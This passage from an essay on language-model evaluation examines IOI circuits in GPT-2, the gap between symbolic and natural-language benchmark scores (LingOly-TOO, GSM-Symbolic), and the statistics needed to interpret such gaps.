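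The choice of names also affects the search for circuits. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, a method that estimates the importance of each connection returned different circuits. The more connections the method kept, the less these circuits overlapped. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the method, since the names are irrelevant to the task. But the experiment with random names suggests that GPT-2 uses the names to some extent, so part of the difference could reflect how the model works. Repeating a search with several sets of names would at least show which connections the method finds each time.

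Wang and colleagues' circuit does not meet strict standards even when it isn't compared with a rival circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether it performs as well as the model, whether removing it destroys all the relevant information, and whether every connection in it is necessary. It failed all three tests, and about 20 per cent of its connections could be removed without making it less faithful. It was still far better than a random set of connections. The circuit seems to be a real but incomplete description of one way the model can do the task.

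### The trouble with "the keys"

The object named in an IOI prompt can affect whether a model completes it correctly, although researchers usually treat the objects as interchangeable. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that GPT-2 small completed 79.7 per cent of their 300 prompts correctly, but failed 42 of the 45 in which the giver hands over "the keys". It failed only 19 of the other 255. In four other random samples of prompts, it still failed at least 75 per cent of those with keys.

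They looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of "keys". But removing the feature didn't help, as the model then got two of the 45 prompts right instead of three. Other features ranked highest in all four of the other samples. The feature probably just responds to the word "keys".

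The scoring may be a simpler explanation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the model's first word was the right name. "The keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the house", and this would count as a failure even if the model gave Mary a higher probability than John. The logit difference between the names would show whether it did. The two scores measure different things, so the 79.7 per cent doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' 99.3.

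The phrase doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' frames either, which introduce every object with "a". The effect therefore comes from one item in a word list, combined with strict scoring. Replacing the objects with nonce words would remove the effect, and the score would probably rise for a reason unrelated to indirect objects.

### What random tokens reveal about a head

Part of the evidence for the circuit comes from meaningless text. Induction heads complete repeated patterns. After A B … A, they attend to B and raise its logit. To check whether a head does this in general, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. At each token in the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that came after it in the first half. Because the tokens are random, a model can't predict the next one from grammar or familiar phrases.

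Two of the circuit's induction heads were among the five highest-scoring heads on this test, and both also raised the logit of the correct next token. In IOI sentences, however, the circuit uses these heads' output as a signal of where "John" appeared. Copying the word after the first "John" to the end of the sentence would be useless, because that word is "went".

In the same sequences, two of the three duplicate-token heads attended strongly to the earlier copy of a random token, but the third, head 0.10, did not. In ordinary web text, head 0.10 does attend to an earlier occurrence when the repeated word is a name, so a researcher who relied on random tokens alone would have concluded incorrectly that it doesn't detect repetition.

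Random tokens are similarly limited as evidence about few-shot learning. They identify heads that match a token with an exact copy of itself. But the new sentence in a few-shot prompt is usually not a copy of any example, and the heads that mattered in Gao and Gao's experiments matched sentences by class, not by exact words. A head's high score on repeated random tokens therefore doesn't show that it matters for few-shot learning. To test that, researchers have to knock the head out while the model is solving few-shot problems.

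### The task without a sentence

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, removed the wording about going to a store and giving someone a drink, and kept only the names. The input is a start marker, three names and a second marker, and the network has to give the name that occurs once. After "John Mary John", the answer is Mary.

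Adhikari trained tiny networks on this from scratch. A network with one layer and one attention head gave both names a probability of about 50 per cent. With two heads it was always right. One head mainly raised the logits of both names, while the other raised the right name and lowered the wrong one. If *a* stands for the right name and *b* for the wrong one, their combined effect is roughly

(*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = 2*a*

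so the wrong name cancels out. The first head is necessary because the network has to choose among all six names in its vocabulary. GPT-2's logit difference considers only the two names in the sentence, so a circuit that scores well on it needs only the second effect. That may be another reason why three connections can do so well.

Adhikari suggests that the circuits of large pretrained models may be more complex than the task requires because these models also have to do many other things. But GPT-2 also has to recognise names in a sentence, which the tiny networks did not have to do. With six names there are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the network can handle names absent from its training, which is the real test in the theory of template tasks.

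A more informative symbolic version would test a pretrained model on the same sentences, with letters or nonce words replacing the names. Searches found no such study. Single letters would be practical because most are one token long, so words would keep the same positions across prompts, though A and I, which are also words, are best left out. Nonce words would all have to split into the same number of tokens, and the researchers would have to choose which of those tokens to use when measuring each head.

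The existing results suggest that the information about position should mostly survive the switch to symbols, since it hardly depends on the names. Head 0.10, however, might stop contributing if "X" doesn't look enough like a name. Comparing the natural and symbolic sentences head by head would show such a change even if the model preferred the right answer every time in both.

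## What the gap between the two scores can show

Comparing a model's attention heads on two versions of a prompt requires access to its internals. Most testers have only the two scores, and very different abilities can produce the same pair of scores.

### Two scores and three unknowns

Suppose that a model solves a share *r* of the natural questions by reasoning. When its reasoning fails, a shortcut based on familiar words gives the right answer with probability *k*. The symbolic version removes the shortcut, but its unfamiliar symbols also spoil a share *c* of the answers that the model would have reached by reasoning. Then

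natural score = r + (1 − r)k

symbolic score = r(1 − c)

Here are two invented models:

| | r | k | c | Natural score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Suppose two models get the same natural-language score and the same symbolic score, fifteen points lower. Model A loses ten of those points because it can no longer use a shortcut, and five because it has trouble with the symbols. Model B reasons better and never uses a shortcut, but it loses all fifteen because of the symbols. A tester who sees only the scores can't tell the two models apart.

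This is only an illustration, but it helps show what an experiment can settle. The gap equals (1 − *r*)*k* + *rc*, so the weight of each cause depends on how well the model reasons. The two scores give only two equations, which can't determine the three unknowns *r*, *k* and *c*, but they do limit *r* to between the symbolic score and the natural one (here 0.45 and 0.60).

Even these limits depend on no shortcut surviving the switch to symbols. A solver that counts the rules in SimpleLogic can have a high symbolic score and an *r* of zero. The equations also leave out the effects of familiar words that mislead and markers that make a test easier, so they can't produce a negative gap like the one Wang and colleagues found with anonymised news.

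### Respelling a language

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried unusually hard to remove familiar words without changing the problem. They used 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, then asks for new translations. The solver is supposed to work out the grammar from the examples, but a model that learned Welsh in training can translate a Welsh puzzle without doing so.

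The researchers gave each language a new spelling by exchanging its letters. They couldn't do this at random, as one of their Turkish puzzles shows. The Turkish suffix for "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The vowels in each pair are made with the lips and tongue in similar positions, so the suffix echoes the vowel before it. An exchange has to keep the pairs together:

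| Meaning | Turkish | e↔o and i↔u | i↔u only |
|---|---|---|---|
| house, without a house | ev, evsiz | ov, ovsuz | ev, evsuz |
| salt, without salt | tuz, tuzsuz | tiz, tizsiz | tiz, tizsiz |

The original rule still works in the third column. In the last column, e goes with -suz, so a solver who looks for vowels that sound alike will be misled.

Specialists in olympiad puzzles wrote separate rules for which letters could be swapped in each of the 82 puzzles. They didn't change people's names or loanwords that help a solver. In a puzzle about Taa, for instance, many students had started by guessing that "bòkòsè" means "box". Knowledge of English, but not of the puzzle's own language, is therefore part of the ability being tested. With up to six new spellings per puzzle, the benchmark has 6,995 question-answer pairs, including the originals. An answer must match exactly to be counted as correct.

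The best score on the original puzzles was about 0.59, and the best on the respelled ones was 0.48, from OpenAI's GPT-5. If we treat these as the scores of one model, the equations allow anything between two extremes. Either *c* is zero and shortcuts give the right answer to 21 per cent of the questions on which reasoning fails, or *k* is zero and the new spelling causes errors on 19 per cent of the questions that reasoning would have got right. Khouja and colleagues consider the lower score the better measure of reasoning. That is correct if *c* is small, so most of the argument depends on their additional experiments.

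### Evidence that models used what they knew

To look for shortcuts, the researchers removed the examples that a solver needs and kept the questions. This is a partial-input baseline.

| Model | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 3% |

GPT-4o sometimes just translated, for example giving the correct Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales". With the new spelling, both models got only about 1 per cent right, excluding answers that are easy to guess (digits, single characters, and yes or no). The new spelling therefore leaves few shortcuts that work without the examples.

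The 8 per cent is probably a low estimate of *k*. A model might recognise Turkish, remember that the vowels in its suffixes depend on the preceding vowel, and still need the examples for the vocabulary. Such knowledge helps only when the examples are present, so the baseline doesn't measure it. The test also covered only two models, neither among the best. If *k* were nevertheless 0.08 for the top scores, *r* would be 0.55 and *c* 0.13, and the shortcut would account for a third of the gap.

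A second piece of evidence is that the gap tends to be larger for widely spoken languages. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 59 points on a Japanese puzzle, 59 on a Finnish one and 57 on an Italian one. The size of the drop was significantly related to the number of speakers at the two hardest levels. This pattern would be expected if models use their knowledge of the language, but it could also arise if respelling makes text harder to process in widely spoken languages than in rare ones. A tokeniser keeps common Italian words whole but splits respelled ones, whereas it probably splits the words of a rare language under any spelling.

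Models could also have memorised the puzzles, which are available online. Khouja and colleagues therefore tested four models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition that nobody had yet published online:

| Model | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% | 8% |

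All four did worse with the new spelling, so remembered answers can't be the whole explanation. The table covers only five puzzles and gives no uncertainty intervals, so it can't show whether memory contributes a little or a lot to the gap on the published puzzles.

### The trial with 172 people

People who speak only English have no knowledge of Kabyle or Amele that respelling could hide, so any difference between the two scores should mostly reflect *c*. Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 such people online, all with a university degree. Half got a puzzle in its original spelling, and half got a respelled one. Each person had up to 45 minutes to work on one of six puzzles, all from the two easiest levels, which are meant for children aged 10 to 14.

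People scored an average of 21.7 per cent with the original spelling and 16.0 per cent with the new one. The paper's main text calls this a decrease of "5.70%", but the unit is percentage points. Relative to the original score, the decrease was 26 per cent.

The uncertainty is large. After adjusting for which puzzles people got, the researchers estimate a loss of 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.07 (p = 0.059). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of 0.3. A separate one-sided test gave p = 0.041, but a two-sided test would have given a value above the usual 0.05 threshold. On individual puzzles, with 13 to 15 people in each group, results range from 16 points worse with the new spelling (Kabyle) to 5 points better (Warlpiri).

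Whether people lose more or less than models depends on how one measures the loss, and on which of the paper's figures for the models one uses:

| Solvers, same six puzzles | Original | Respelled | Loss in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 | 26% |
| Models, figures in the appendix | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 | 46% |
| Models, figures in the main text | 45% | 37% | 8.6 | 19% |

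The paper doesn't explain the difference between the last two rows, which may come from different sets of models. According to the appendix, models lose about twice as much as people, which shows that the models benefit from knowledge of the languages. But by the numbers in the main text, models lose a smaller share of their score than people do.

The choice of unit matters even more when one applies the human result to the best models. Because *c* is a share of the answers reached by reasoning, not a number of points, one cannot simply subtract 5.7 points from their gap of 11 and attribute the remaining half or so to shortcuts. If the new spelling made the best models lose the same 26 per cent of those answers, a respelled score of 0.48 would imply an *r* of 0.65, which is higher than the natural score. The symbols would then explain more than the whole gap.

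The trial used six easy puzzles, so its result can't be assumed to hold for the other 76. Only half of the participants scored above the level of random guessing, so the trial mostly measures how often beginners get started at all. People given respelled puzzles also seem to have spent less time on them, perhaps because they lost motivation, which is not an obvious reason for a language model to fail. Part of the human gap may not belong to *c*. In the puzzle on Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy, knowing "population" and "urban" helps with the Latin words "populum" and "urbs", and respelling removes that help. The trial shows that respelling may well make a puzzle harder for someone who doesn't know the language. That is a good reason not to attribute the models' whole gap to knowledge, but the trial doesn't give a number to subtract from it.

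### Controls for each unknown

Different additional tests give information about different parts of the equations:

| Control | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't know the original words solve both versions | c, for people | Other symbols may be hard for models |
| Partial input, in both versions | k, and any shortcut that survives in the symbolic version | Misses knowledge that helps only with the full text |
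| Several namings of the same items | How much c varies, since r and k stay fixed | All the namings may share a difficulty |
| A glossary of the new words | The part of c that comes from learning vocabulary | Restores k if it leads back to the original words |
| More room for reasoning, in both versions | The part of c that extra work can overcome | Raises r as well |
| New problems | The part of k that comes from remembered answers | Leaves general knowledge of the subject, and r may differ |

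None of these measures *r* directly. It follows from either equation once the tester has an estimate of *k* or *c*.

Khouja and colleagues' results with more reasoning illustrate one of the weaknesses. On the respelled puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 with reasoning and 0.30 without, and o3-mini scored 0.31 at high effort and 0.13 at low. At low effort, o3-mini left 1,208 of 6,995 answers empty, many because it ran out of tokens. Extra reasoning could have helped the models find the grammar more often, which raises *r*, or cope better with strange words, which lowers *c*. If the natural score stayed the same while the symbolic one rose, a lower *c* would be the more likely explanation. On planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned for much longer under random names, which suggests that some of the difficulty of new symbols leads to longer reasoning instead of errors.

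Another useful control is to give the model the grammatical rules in both versions of a puzzle. *r* should then approach 1, leaving few failures for a shortcut to correct, so the gap approaches *c*. Khouja and colleagues tried this only with the respelled version. They added solution steps written by their own specialists to the prompts for two puzzles, and the average score of four models rose from 0.66 to 0.76. So at least some of the errors came from failing to find the rules. The remaining 24 per cent could be errors in applying the rules or in handling the strings. Giving the same steps with the original spelling would help to separate these, although two puzzles, chosen because their solutions are short, would not be enough.

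The best recent evidence from new problems comes from Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*. They tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad while these were still secret, and members of the official jury graded a selection of the answers by the rules they use for students. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. The lowest gold-medal score was 70. Sánchez and colleagues note that earlier work had consistently found that even the strongest models did poorly on such puzzles.

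Since nobody had published the problems, remembered answers can't explain this result. Knowledge of the languages is a less likely explanation than it would be for Italian, because all five have very little text online. To check, Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and the background information from the problems. Seven models' scores changed by −11.7 to +7.4 points, and every model's confidence interval included zero. They conclude that prior knowledge doesn't significantly help.

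However, the intervals are too wide to rule out an important effect. For Claude Opus 4.8, the interval runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10. Averaged over the models, scores on the problem about Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, fell by 5.8 points (interval 1.9 to 9.9). The words themselves also stayed the same, so some models could perhaps have recognised a language without its name. In a separate multiple-choice test, nine models picked out real words of these languages 37 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Respelling the five problems as Khouja and colleagues do would be a stricter test.

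### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

A tester has to know whether there is a gap before explaining it. The best-known dispute about this concerns *GSM-Symbolic*, which varies the names and numbers in school mathematics problems but still uses ordinary words. Comparing scores on the varied problems with scores on the originals raises the same statistical questions as comparing scores on symbolic and natural-language versions.

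The benchmark has 100 templates made from 100 published problems, with 50 new variants of each. Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants than on the originals. When only the names changed, the original scores were close to the middle of the new ones. Scores fell more when the numbers changed. The paper presents these results as support for the hypothesis that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

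*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) re-examined these figures and objected mainly that each model's original score depends on only 100 questions. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, for example, got 88 of them right, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 80 to 93 per cent. Its average on the variants, 82.1 per cent, lies inside that interval. Tested individually, three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the variants and one was significantly better.

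Most of the models did decline, though, and a pattern across many models can be meaningful even if no single result is. But related models, such as two versions of Phi, don't count as independent evidence. When only one model from each of seven families was included, the decline was just significant using the largest model from each (p = 0.047) and not quite significant using the smallest (p = 0.078).

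The same analysis found a flaw in a template printed in the original paper. The published problem involves 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500, so it can't generate that problem. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder. The analysis used a separate test of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would complete all three calculations in this problem 86.6 per cent of the time with numbers like the originals and 82.1 per cent of the time with those of the template. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's whole decline of 5.9 points, though it comes from one template. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was under one point.

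Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and could therefore analyse the answers to individual questions. Their statistical model predicts whether an answer is correct from two things: whether the question is an original or a variant, and how difficult its template is. The second part is necessary because 50 variants of one problem don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a model can't solve the problem about the toys, it will probably fail most of the variants too. With a correlation of 0.4 between variants (an invented figure), 5,000 questions from 100 templates would contain about as much information as

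5000 / (1 + 49 × 0.4) ≈ 243

independent ones.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant difference between originals and variants. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one, so the result suggests that some models really were affected, though Długosz and colleagues stress how few there were. They confirmed that the numbers in the variants are larger overall. To allow for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so that each extra digit adds about 1 to the sum. When they included this sum in the analysis, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

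They also tried to find out what was going wrong. In Microsoft's phi-2, the difference disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculations, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. In Google's gemma-2b, it disappeared when the worked examples listed the given quantities under a heading, perhaps because this makes it easier to keep track of what each number refers to. Like the controls for *c*, these experiments handle one side skill for the model to see whether the gap closes. But in five of the eight models the difference lost significance under all four new prompts, and showing that two prompts had different effects requires a direct test of the difference between them, not just a significant result with one and a nonsignificant result with the other.

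*GSM-Symbolic*'s largest declines came from a different change, adding a detail that was meant to be irrelevant. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and on Sunday "five of them were a bit smaller than average". Many models subtracted the five smaller kiwis from the total. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent on such problems, a drop far too large to be chance.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether these details are irrelevant. The original set was never released, so the paper uses 945 similar generated problems. GPT-5.5 checked them and judged only 117 of the added details to be clearly irrelevant. On the full set, the decline in scores closely matched the original one. On the 117, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by at most two points, and none of the declines was statistically significant. Many of the models' apparent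 errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of an odd question. But the filter could have selected the details that are easiest for any language model to dismiss. A second AI checker also often disagreed with the first, keeping 36 per cent of the problems instead of 12. Human judgements of the 945 problems, made without seeing the models' answers, would be better evidence.

### How precisely a test measures the gap

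Many benchmark studies don't report enough to show whether a gap could be chance. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks for their 2025 study of construct validity, found that only about 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. For a natural-symbolic gap, the analysis can be simple if the tester has kept the answers to each item. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions in both versions:

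| | Symbolic right | Symbolic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural right | 40 | 20 |
| Natural wrong | 5 | 35 |

The scores are again 60 and 45 per cent. If they came from two unrelated sets of 100 questions, the gap of 15 points would have a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 29. With paired items, only the 25 questions on which the versions disagree matter. If *u* is the number right only in the natural version, *v* the number right only in the symbolic one, and *n* the number of items, the standard error is

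√(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n

This comes to 4.8 points, and the interval narrows to between 6 and 24. The model got five questions right only with symbols. Neither a loss of shortcuts nor trouble with the symbols can explain these, so they must come from random variation or from familiar words that misled the model.

Pairing does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of names. With 400 paired items like those above, the standard error from the items would be 2.4 points. But if every item used the same naming, and scores varied between namings as much as QwQ-32B's did in Blocksworld, the total standard error would be about 12 points. Khouja and colleagues avoid much of this problem by drawing new spellings for each puzzle, so the effect of an unlucky choice in one tends to average out over all 82 puzzles.

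GPT-5's reported score falls from 0.48 to 0.29 when each question is scored on its worst spelling. As with other worst-case scores, chance could cause much of this drop. If a question has six parts and a model gets each part right 48 per cent of the time under every spelling, its expected score on the worst of six spellings is only 0.23. Real questions differ in difficulty, which reduces the effect of chance, but the 0.29 still does not measure sensitivity to spelling.

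Gaps are especially hard to compare between strong and weak models. Suppose two models both have a *k* of 0.2 and a *c* of 0.1. If the first solves 10 per cent of the questions by reasoning, it scores 28 per cent on the natural version and 9 per cent on the symbolic one. If the second solves 90 per cent by reasoning, it scores 92 and 81 per cent. The gap is 19 points for the first model and 11 for the second, although the shortcut and the difficulty with symbols are the same for both. The smaller drops that Khouja and colleagues find in reasoning models could therefore mean that those models rely less on shortcuts when reasoning fails, or only that their reasoning fails less often.

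Near the bottom of the scale, a model has few points to lose. Khouja and colleagues ran into this when they tested whether awkward tokens explain their gap. They gave the multilingual model Aya 23 the puzzles in the usual form, with a dash between all the letters of the unfamiliar language, and with every letter as a separate token:

| Form of the text | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
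| Usual tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Separating the letters didn't raise either score, and the researchers conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the gap. But the gap shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6 with dashes, because the original spelling lost most of its advantage. That would fit the opposite conclusion, that the original spelling is easier in large part because its tokens are familiar. The experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion, because the scores are so low and the two altered forms produced many more unreadable answers. Testing a model that solves about half of the puzzles would give a much clearer answer.
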